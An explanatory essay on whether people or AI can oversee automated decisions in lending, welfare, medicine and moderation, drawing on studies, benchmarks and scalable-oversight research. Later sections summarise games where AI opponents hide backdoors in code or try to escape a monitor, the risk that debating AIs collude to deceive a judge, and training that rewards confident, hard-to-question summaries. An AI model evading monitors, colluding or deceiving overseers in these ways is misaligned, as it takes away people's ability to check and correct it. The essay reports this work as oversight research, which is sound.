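People can sometimes reduce a score's racial disparities without extra information. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a program that learned when to show people a risk score, instead of always showing it. The people's decisions had smaller racial gaps in both kinds of error than the score alone. They wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk less often than the score did, and about as often as the score wrongly rated white defendants as high-risk. But they also missed more of the black defendants who were risky. The score had the largest racial disparities of any method in the study,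 although it never used race and the people could see each defendant's race.

### Why the results differ

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements it covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as a loan officer does.

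They measured differences in standard deviations, which makes unlike tasks comparable. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended mostly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46, but when the AI did, adding people worsened its performance by 0.54.

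An experiment in their collection shows this well, because the AI was equally accurate in two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 pictures. In the hotel review task, they must have changed at least four of its 73 correct answers per 100 reviews to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

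If that is right, human review will tend to stop helping at about the point where AI becomes better than people at the task. But this is a tendency across many experiments, and their results varied widely. The experiments also usually measured some kind of performance other than fairness between groups. They all predate the current generation of AI, though more capable AI would outperform people at more tasks, so human review would tend to help less often.

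Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the meta-analysis, argues that the design of the experiments was partly to blame because it gave people little chance to learn how to work with the AI. People cannot learn when a system is unreliable if nobody tells them which of its answers were wrong. The professionals in the European experiment also complained about the lack of feedback.

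The access people had to other information explains much of the remaining disagreement:

| Study | Reviewers | What they knew that the system did not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Online workers | Race and gender only | Worse than the score alone |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | At most gender and nationality | Did not stop discrimination |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare call workers | The call and the family's records | Often corrected faulty scores |
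| Ben-Michael and colleagues | A judge | The hearing and case papers | Better than the score alone |

The pattern fits the argument that people are useful because they can look beyond a fixed list of inputs. It also suggests that whether human review improves the bank's decisions depends on what the officer can find out. An officer who sees only the score and the credit report is in the same position as Green and Chen's participants and will probably make the decisions worse, but one who can call the applicant and ask about the missed payments might improve them.

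Overseers need more than information. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier framework with four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention and behaviour, and the intention to do the job properly. Allegheny's workers had the power and the knowledge. A loan officer whose manager questions every override lacks some of that power, even if the procedures grant it, and one whose bonus depends on the number of loans may lack the intention to do the job properly.

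A reviewer's knowledge also doesn't help if they share the system's bias. AlgoSoc's *Designing a ‘fair’ human-in-the-loop* (2025) describes a fairness workshop, held that year, where participants studied two systems, one in health care and one in welfare. They concluded that developers had built both systems on the biased intuitions of the people meant to check them. A bank has a similar problem if it trains a model on its officers' past decisions and then asks the same officers to find the model's bias.

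Human reviewers may be fairer when they are aware of discrimination. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, and found no such pattern. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert. If so, the effect may fade as people forget it.

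### What oversight rules take for granted

Governments have mostly written their rules as if reviewers were reliable. Green examined 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they ask for:

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | A token signature is enough to escape the rule |
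| Stress that people have discretion | 14 | People often use discretion to make decisions worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients rarely help |

Many laws of the first kind let people ask for human review after a machine has decided. This puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

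Green's larger complaint is that an ineffective reviewer can do more harm than having no reviewer. When critics object to a faulty algorithm, an agency can point to the person who makes the final decision. Two US state supreme courts allowed risk scores in sentencing partly because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. If judges weigh the scores badly, their discretion has helped to justify the tool without making it safer. The EDPS likewise warns that organisations should not use a human reviewer to deflect responsibility for a system's decisions.

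He proposes that agencies explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the document, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. For a bank, this would mean measuring *c* and *w* for each group before launch, instead of assuming that officers will catch the errors.

Green goes a little far in saying that the vast majority of research shows people can't oversee algorithms reliably. Many of the studies he relies on gave people no information the algorithm lacked, and he mentions the Allegheny study only briefly as an exception. But his conclusion is careful. He does not want governments to leave decisions to algorithms alone, and he thinks some algorithms should not be used at all, even with a reviewer.

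### How oversight wears people down

Half of Green and Chen's participants finished within 12 minutes. An experiment that short can't show what happens to someone who checks a machine's work every day for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that doing this checking gradually destroys the abilities it requires.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem she called an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less its operator practises the task or follows what is going on. The operator still has to step in when something unusual happens, but by then is badly prepared. A loan officer who has spent five years confirming a scorecard's decisions may no longer be able to assess a difficult application without it.

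AI agents make this worse because there is much more to check. A scorecard produces one number, while an agent produces a plan, a stream of actions and its own account of them, faster than anybody can read. It also sends repeated permission requests, and people pay less attention as they approve more of them, as Anthropic's testers did within a single session.

Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which small groups of experts from psychology and computer science did a much simpler job, checking how OpenAI's o4-mini model had graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer where they had learned the AI was weak. The researchers were exploring what overseers need, and did not measure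 how many errors each approach caught.

Under the formula, the effect of fatigue depends on how it changes the officer's decisions. Suppose the scorecard is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a fresh officer catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of correct decisions. If tiredness makes him approve nearly everything, he might catch only 10 per cent of the errors and overturn 0.6 per cent of correct decisions. The error rate after review would then be about 9.5 per cent, slightly better than with no review. If he still overturns 3 per cent of correct decisions but catches only 20 per cent of the errors, the error rate rises to 10.7 per cent, which is worse than with no review.

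Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired reviewers could make the AI worse. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well, and train later versions on it. If reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident, simple summaries, which are harder to question. They present this as a risk and have not observed the full loop.

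Their remedies cover both the software and the way an organisation runs its reviews. A bank could apply several of them:

| Remedy | What the bank would do |
|---|---|
| Deciding first | Have officers record their own decision before they see the AI's |
| Choosing what to ask | Let software check routine details, and save officers for matters of judgment |
| Planted errors | Mix in files with known mistakes and see whether officers find them |
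| Practice | Have officers decide some applications without any AI |
| Breaks and rotation | Limit how long anyone reviews, and vary the work |
| Separate roles | Keep anyone who gains from approvals out of the reviewing |

Planted errors are especially useful because they let the bank estimate *c*. If officers catch 50 out of 100, the true share is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. To estimate *w*, the bank would also have to include files in which it knows the decision was sound.

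Each remedy has a drawback. An officer who decides first has to assess the whole file, so the AI saves much less time than it was supposed to. Monitoring how quickly officers work and how often they disagree with the AI is a form of surveillance, and managers may later use the data against them. If a bank rewards officers for disagreeing, some will invent disagreements. There is also early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

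Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is plausible, but their evidence on agents includes many self-reports from programmers and a study of essay writing that measured brain activity, so loan officers' skills may not decline at the same rate as those of the people studied.

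Another critic might say that better-behaved AI will make vigilant reviewers unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has yet shown AI that needs no oversight, and that training AI on the preferences of tired people cannot produce it. That answers anyone who wants to drop human review today, but it doesn't show that people must always do the reviewing, since Mitchell and colleagues themselves suggest that "guardian agents" could watch the overseer for signs of fatigue and raise an alert.

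## Has AI overtaken people at understanding the everyday world?

The argument for AI supervision depends on AI understanding everyday situations better than people do. In 2018, Conitzer considered people unsurpassed at this, but AI has since matched them on some tests that compare the two.

"Understanding the everyday world" covers several abilities, and AI has progressed faster at some than at others. Suppose a scoring system refuses a disabled man help at home on the basis of his questionnaire, and a caseworker checks the decision by visiting his home, which she has never seen before. She might watch him make tea, judge whether a wheelchair would fit through his bathroom door, and realise that he can't go shopping when the lift is broken. She might also notice that his daughter's presence is the only reason he says he is coping.

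### Following events on video

AI does very well on older video tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists a score of 90 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on Video-MME, a general benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing AI systems).

Such scores can mislead, because models can answer many video questions without following the video. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks. On 35 of them, systems that saw no pictures came close to the accuracy of a model that had the video, using clues in the questions and answer options. On 51 benchmarks where the researchers shuffled the frames, the models typically kept 96 per cent of their accuracy. But a caseworker would need to see the tea-making in order to tell whether the man stumbled before or after he picked up the kettle.

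Song and colleagues then selected 840 of the hardest questions that couldn't be answered with these shortcuts. *WeMM-Video* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 86.4 per cent on the old Video-MME but 58.8 per cent on this selection. Any set of hard questions would lower the score, so the drop alone doesn't show that people would do better.

*Video-MME-v2* (2026) compares AI models with people on 800 videos, most of them too recent for the models to have trained on. Human experts scored 90.7 out of 100, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.4. In one task, a character fakes his death, and the viewer has to spot the signs that he has died, notice details that don't fit, work out why he staged it and draw the right conclusion.

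The test disadvantaged the models in two ways. The team revised its questions after trying them on leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and this process favours questions those models find difficult. Technical limits also restricted the video input some models received. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, received 50 frames per video, or about one every 12 seconds for a video of average length. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the gap may now be much smaller than it was in April 2026.

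People aren't always good at such tasks either. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) uses questions that can't be answered without looking at the pictures. People got 80 per cent right on two of its three tasks but only 44 per cent on the other, where guessing would give 25 per cent. An AI could beat people on that task and still be wrong half the time.

Newer models still miss a lot. In *BVB* (2026), a model watches a video and writes code to rebuild it in Blender, a 3D animation program. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had the best overall score, but even the best model lost nearly half of the facts it could have recovered from the video. It may have noticed some of these facts but failed to rebuild them. Most people couldn't do the task at all, so although the result shows a limit of AI, it doesn't show that people do better.

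### Judging space and objects

*Show, Don't Tell* (2026) tests orientation, perspective, navigation and the paths of moving objects. A perspective question might show a bathroom from the doorway and ask what someone sitting in the bath would have on their left. People did better than GPT-5.4, the best model that answered in words, on every group of tasks:

| Ability | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
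| Perception | 97% | 75% |
| Understanding | 86% | 44% |
| Reasoning | 78% | 57% |
| Interaction | 88% | 70% |
| Overall | 88% | 61% |

According to the paper, most of the difficulty comes from tracking how objects relate to each other when the viewpoint changes. Models that answered with pictures did no better, so the problem isn't just putting the answer into words. The best of them, GPT Image 2, scored 54 per cent.

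Poor visual perception doesn't fully explain the gap between models and people either. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) tests models on scenes described in text instead of images. The best model still scored 59 per cent overall, well below people, and none reached 10 per cent at cognitive mapping (building a mental map of a place).

Models are improving at spatial tasks. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 50 per cent on a visualisation task, compared with 36 per cent for the best earlier model and about 79 per cent for people. An AI overseer could avoid some of these problems by asking for measurements. For example, it could compare the widths of a wheelchair and a door without having to visualise them.

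### Common sense in writing

SimpleBench is a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. A question in this style might describe someone putting ice cubes in a hot frying pan and ask how many whole cubes are left some minutes later. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, so the numbers in the question are a distraction. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark's creators wanted questions that were relatively easy for people but challenging for the models of the time.

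Models caught up quickly on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning. People averaged 83.7 per cent, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 41.7 per cent. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led SimpleBench's table with 76.4 per cent. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* later put Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9 per cent. *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, records a table from 8 September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent, though the company says it could not recheck the source.

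If that figure is right, the AI is about level with people, not clearly ahead. Only nine people took the test, answering 25 questions each, so chance could move the human average by about five points in either direction, which is more than the AI's lead. Still, it is impressive for models to match people on questions chosen because models got them wrong.

But a written question includes every fact needed to answer it, whereas the caseworker has to notice the broken lift before she can reason about it.

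### Reading people's situations and motives

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. In the usual test, someone has a false belief and the person being tested has to predict what they will do. For example, a woman puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, someone else moves them, and the person being tested has to say where she will look. Early results suggested that language models were close to human ability.

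Researchers have since written more varied tests. *CogToM* (2026) tests 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 questions of 46 kinds. It reports fundamental differences between models and people in theory of mind, the ability that lets someone recognise a remark about a room's temperature as a request to close the window. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor the usual ways of improving reasoning reliably help. This is a reason not to assume that progress in mathematics or programming will carry over to social judgment, although coordinating with others is different from understanding a claimant.

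The gap between AI and people is easier to measure with video. In *SF20K Competition 2025* (2026), research teams entered systems that answered questions about the stories in videos. The best system got 65.7 per cent right, compared with 91.7 per cent for people. The systems still struggled, among other things, to follow causes over a long story, recognise a character in widely separated scenes, and combine facial expressions with dialogue. A caseworker does something similar when she sees a man glance at his daughter before he says he is fine. A written test might state that he glanced at her, which gives away much of the answer.

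### Coping with the unfamiliar

The benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests how well a system handles unfamiliar situations. Its abstract, turn-based environments come without instructions and don't rely on language or outside knowledge. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve every environment.

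ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results from September 2026, each using a different harness (the software that connects the model to the game). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories.

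ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The higher one is a better guide to what an AI overseer could do, since whoever ran it could use the features its developer provides. With those features, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public. The median for each level excluded anyone who failed to finish it, so it probably overstates how well people do.

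Other models have since caught up with Astra. In November 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98 per cent. The leaderboard doesn't list the harness, but its score for GPT-6 matches the higher of that model's two results.

Abstract puzzles, however, are weak evidence about everyday life. Their rules are fixed, the same move always has the same effect, and each has a definite goal. A caseworker, by contrast, may face a claimant who misremembers dates or hides something embarrassing, and may never learn whether she decided correctly. ARC Prize accepts that the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call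 this AGI [artificial general intelligence] yet". TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, covered users' complaints about failures in the model that had just scored 100 per cent.

### Why a high average does not settle the matter

An overseer matters most for unusual cases, and a good average can hide poor results on them. Suppose an AI and a caseworker could each review the same 1,000 files:

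| Reviewer | Right on 900 ordinary files | Right on 100 unusual files | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 99% | 70% | 96.1% |
| Caseworker | 95% | 85% | 94.0% |

The AI is better overall. But if the scoring system decides the ordinary files and refers only the unusual ones, the AI will get 30 of the unusual files wrong, compared with 15 for the caseworker.

Most benchmarks are too small to measure rare failures. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 cases, a test of 213 questions has about an 80 per cent chance of missing it.

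The same average can also describe two different kinds of model. SimpleBench puts each question to a model five times and averages the results. A model could score 80 per cent by always getting the same four-fifths of the questions right, or by getting every question right four times in five. A council using the first kind could learn which cases to keep for people. With the second kind, it could ask each question five times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 94 per cent of the time if the mistakes were independent. Someone has to find out which kind a model is before relying on it.

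Video-MME-v2 builds consistency into its scoring by asking four linked questions about each video. When they test the same ability in different ways, the score is:

*group score = (correct answers ÷ 4)²*

A model that answers three out of four questions correctly therefore scores 56 per cent instead of 75. When the questions form a chain of reasoning, answers after the first mistake don't count. A model that misses the first clues gets no credit for correctly concluding that the character faked his death.

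Oversight often involves a series of steps like this. The caseworker has to notice the daughter, doubt the man's answer, speak to him alone and reconsider the decision. If mistakes at each step are independent, a reviewer who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will get all four right only 66 per cent of the time.

Benchmarks usually count every mistake equally, so getting the colour of a kettle wrong counts as much as failing to see that a man needed both hands on the worktop to stay upright. Song and colleagues examined the errors of a recent Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 76 video benchmarks. The most common problem was fine details of people's actions on 27 of them and the positions of objects on 13. Both kinds of detail matter when deciding what help someone needs at home.

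### Better reasoning and better access to information

A benchmark usually gives people and AI much the same material, so it mainly compares how well they use it. But a caseworker can get more information by telephoning the person concerned, asking their doctor for a letter or visiting their home. Part of the human advantage is therefore access to information, and a model that reasoned better would not remove that part.

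Suppose the decisive fact is missing from the file in 30 per cent of cases. When they have all the facts, the AI decides correctly 98 per cent of the time and the caseworker 90 per cent. Without the decisive fact, each is right half the time. Calls and visits turn up the missing fact in three cases out of four:

| Reviewer | File only | File, calls and visits |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 78% | 87% |
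| AI | 84% | 94% |

The AI reasons better throughout, but with only the file, it does worse than a caseworker who can make calls and visits. A council that compared them on written files alone would choose the AI, which would be the wrong choice unless the council also gave it a way to gather more information.

Some of what looks like poor understanding in AI models may come from how people set up the test. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by more than 35 points when it could keep its earlier reasoning. In Song and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 gained about 20 points on the hardest video questions when it could use software tools instead of working from a fixed input.

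A council could give an AI much of the caseworker's access. With permission, the AI could read medical records, question the man by phone and look at his kitchen on a video call. An AI with a recording of the call and the family's records would have had much of the information that helped Allegheny County's child-welfare workers correct faulty scores, though it might not have used the information as well.

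A home visit is harder for AI to replace. A camera shows only what somebody points it at, and the daughter may be holding it. A caseworker can open the fridge, smell the damp or talk to the neighbour on the stairs. But a caseworker with 40 files to finish may not visit anyone, while an AI could telephone every claimant the same afternoon. Some people would tell an AI less than they would tell a caseworker, though others might find it less embarrassing to talk to.

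### Where the premise holds

The premise that AI understands the everyday world better than people holds for some abilities and not for others:

| Ability | Is AI better than people? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzles with fixed rules | Yes | New puzzles that people solve more efficiently |
| Common sense in writing | About level | A clear lead over hundreds of people instead of nine |
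| Following events on video | Not in the 2026 comparisons | A current model matching experts on linked questions |
| Space and objects | Not in the 2026 comparisons | A current model matching people when the viewpoint changes |
| People's motives | Not on film, and unsettled in writing | A current model matching people on scenes where nobody states the motive |

The three findings that AI has not overtaken people could already be out of date, because they come from tests of models older than GPT-6. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 8 per cent in July 2026 to at least 62.7 per cent in September, and its newer models may have improved as much at video or spatial tasks. The comparisons would need to be repeated to show whether AI now wins them.

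Even if AI beat people on every row, that would be only indirect evidence about oversight. A more useful test would give caseworkers and a current AI several thousand real cases, including many unusual ones, in which later investigation had established the right answer. Both could call claimants and ask for documents. If the AI made fewer serious mistakes on the unusual cases, the premise would hold for that kind of decision, even if the AI still failed at spatial tasks such as picturing a bathroom from the other side.

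## Does broader capability make an AI a good overseer?

A general AI might understand the everyday world better than any caseworker and still be worse than a specialised system at that system's own task. For example, hospitals use specialised software to find bleeding in brain scans. A general AI can read the patient's whole history, but it may be worse at reading the scan. Whether it can catch the software's mistakes depends on what each of them is good at:

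| The overseer is | Example | Why it might catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| Better at everything | A language model rechecks posts that a simple filter has removed | It would usually have decided correctly itself |
| Better at context but worse at the task | A general AI checks a scan reader against the patient's history | It knows facts that the scan doesn't show |
| Worse at both | A small language model checks a program that a larger one wrote | Checking can be easier than doing |

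### Better at everything

Social media companies have used specialised classifiers for years to find posts that break their rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes a test in which new language models detected celebrity impersonation better than both the company's existing software and its human reviewers. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta later claimed that its language models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people when enforcing its content policies.

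These are Meta's own figures, and they compare the new AI with the people and software it may replace. They don't show how well it would oversee a classifier. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board considers the approach promising but warns that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

Even if the general AI is more accurate on average, we can't infer from that how many of the classifier's errors it will catch. Suppose the classifier misjudges 50 posts in 1,000 and the language model misjudges 30. If the language model's decision always stands, 30 decisions will be wrong, and the only reason to keep the classifier is that it is fast and cheap.

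The company could instead send disagreements to a person. If the two systems never make the same mistake, and the person settles every disagreement correctly, no errors remain. But if the language model's 30 mistakes are all among the classifier's 50, the two agree on those 30 posts, so the person never sees them.

### Better at context but worse at the task

The best example of this combination comes from the early detection of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The specialised system COMPOSER estimates a patient's risk from data such as vital signs and laboratory results, but it can't read doctors' notes. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to read them.

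On its own, COMPOSER raises an alarm at a score of 0.6. In the combined system, a score above 0.75 always raises an alarm, and the language model checks patients who score between 0.5 and 0.75. It searches their notes for signs and symptoms, which a separate calculator uses to rank the possible illnesses. The system raises an alarm for these patients only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection.

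| System | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| Language model alone, using the notes | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| COMPOSER, with the language model checking uncertain scores | 72.1% | 52.9% |

The language model was much worse than COMPOSER at finding sepsis, but its checks made the alarms more accurate. When two emergency departments used the combined system in 2024, 58.2 per cent of its alarms were right, compared with 25.1 per cent for COMPOSER alone. These figures don't measure whether patients did better.

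The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, is far weaker than today's leading models. Its main advantage was access to the notes. How the hospital used it also mattered, because a simpler version that did not weigh sepsis against other illnesses reached only 31.9 per cent.

A similar check might help with brain scans. Calcium deposits can look like bleeding, so a specialised AI that reads scans may raise a false alarm. A general AI that found the same deposit in last year's report would have good reason to question the alarm, even if it couldn't tell calcium from blood in the image.

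Context can also mislead an AI, as *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) warns. A long history of strokes might make it too ready to accept that a patient is bleeding. It might also ignore the scan. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-26B, which was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the majority view of three radiologists. As with the video benchmarks, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the image. A hospital could check this by giving the overseer another patient's scan and seeing whether its answer changes.

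In lending, a general AI may add nothing if it has only the same facts as the scorecard. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compared small language models with LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. Given one borrower who repaid and one who didn't, LightGBM ranked them correctly 73 per cent of the time. The language models, which had no training for the task, did so 61 to 67 per cent of the time. Combining the best of them with LightGBM gave 70 per cent, worse than LightGBM alone.

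An AI may also need specific training to check another system's work. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, tested two older general models on radiology reports without training them for the task. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) similarly found that a language model was poor at comparing reports with an image classifier's scores until it was trained to do so. It then beat another checker with the same scores by 18 to 33 percentage points on most kinds of error. But this system checks the report against the classifier's scores without checking the scores themselves, so it would not detect the classifier's mistakes.

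General AI could eventually become better than specialised systems at their tasks too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against expecting this, because a system that concentrates on one task can typically improve more at it than a system that spends capacity on unrelated tasks. If that is right, hospitals and banks will often have an overseer that knows more about the person than the system it oversees, but is worse at the specialised task.

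### Worse at both

A weak overseer can be useful when mistakes are easy to recognise, just as someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one. A circuit breaker, to which the Etzionis compared their AI Guardians, is useful in the same way.

Several narrow systems can also expose errors by disagreeing. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to monitor a commercial system that detects bleeding in the brain. The monitors did the same task as the detector and knew nothing about the patient beyond the scan. On 2,919 scans, the results were:

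| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five monitors agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one monitor disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If radiologists rechecked every scan on which any monitor disagreed with the detector, they would recheck 1,302 scans. They would see 77 per cent of the detector's errors, but the detector had been right about two-thirds of the scans they rechecked. The 138 errors that no monitor flagged mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. A patient's history might help with some of these, which is a reason to want a broader overseer as well.

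Fang and colleagues used stricter thresholds to reduce the number of rechecks. Even so, when only 5 per cent of patients had a bleed, the monitors' false alarms about negative results outweighed the gain in accuracy. The detector was already correct on 98 per cent of those results, so the monitors had few errors to find.

### Methods of scalable oversight

Researchers have developed several methods for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people can't easily check unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Most of this research assumes the overseer is weaker than the system it checks, so it is most relevant where the overseer is worse at the task.

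One method is critique, which William Saunders and colleagues studied in 2022. A model produces an answer, and the same model or another one lists flaws in the answer. A person then checks each alleged flaw before deciding whether to accept the answer. At the bank, a critic might point out that a rejection ignores the hospital letter, and the loan officer would only need to read the letter to check. The officer would still miss any flaw that the critic missed.

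Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. Two AIs defend opposite answers and reply to each other over several rounds, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim will be easier to expose than to defend. A scorecard can't argue, so the bank would need one general AI to defend the rejection and another to attack it. The method could fail if the two AIs cooperated to deceive the judge, or if the wrong answer were easier to argue for.

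In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a training method based on written principles. A model writes an answer, criticises it using a principle from a list, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. An AI then compares pairs of new answers and chooses the one that follows the principles better, and developers use these choices to reward the model in further training. People write the principles but don't have to judge every answer. A bank might include the principle that illness is not a sign of irresponsibility, though the AI would still have to decide how much weight to give the missed payments.

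In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Collin Burns and colleagues tested in 2023, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and use it to label new examples. They then train a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model can outperform its supervisor because it already has much of the ability the task needs and doesn't copy every mistake.

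Critique and debate help someone judge a particular answer, so a bank could use them on a single file. The other two methods shape a model during training, so the bank would still need to check what the model does afterwards.

### How success changes with the gap

How far behind can an overseer fall before it stops being useful? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one AI tries to get past another. They scored capability with Elo ratings, a system from chess. For general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. They also gave each model separate ratings for how well it played as overseer and as opponent in each game. The game ratings predict the result:

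*overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))*

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50 per cent chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9 per cent.

In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two AIs is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer tries to find a harmful function that its opponent has hidden in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

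More capable models were better overseers in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, and capability helped the overseer more than its opponent. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the opponent more because stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor, not because they hid it better.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points above the overseer in general capability:

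| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time in Debate, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

These estimates come from curves fitted to the game results. They assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, with the number of steps chosen to give the best chance of success. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks, all of which have to succeed.

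A bank can't use these results to estimate how often its overseer will catch a wrongful rejection. The opponents in the games had instructions to evade oversight, while a scorecard doesn't try to hide its mistakes. A scorecard also has no Chatbot Arena rating, so that measure can't show the gap in general capability between it and the overseer. The bank's overseer would be the more generally capable of the two. Engels and colleagues left that case out of their analysis of nested oversight because they considered a trusted overseer that was already stronger to be enough.

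The games are easier than lending in one respect, though, because each has a definite winner, whereas the bank never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. The games would become more relevant if the bank replaced its scorecard with a general AI that could pursue its own goals.

### AI that repairs other AI

Overseeing a system can mean fixing it as well as correcting its decisions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception, social bias and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways of retraining a small model, tried them and shared the results.

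Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

*share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)*

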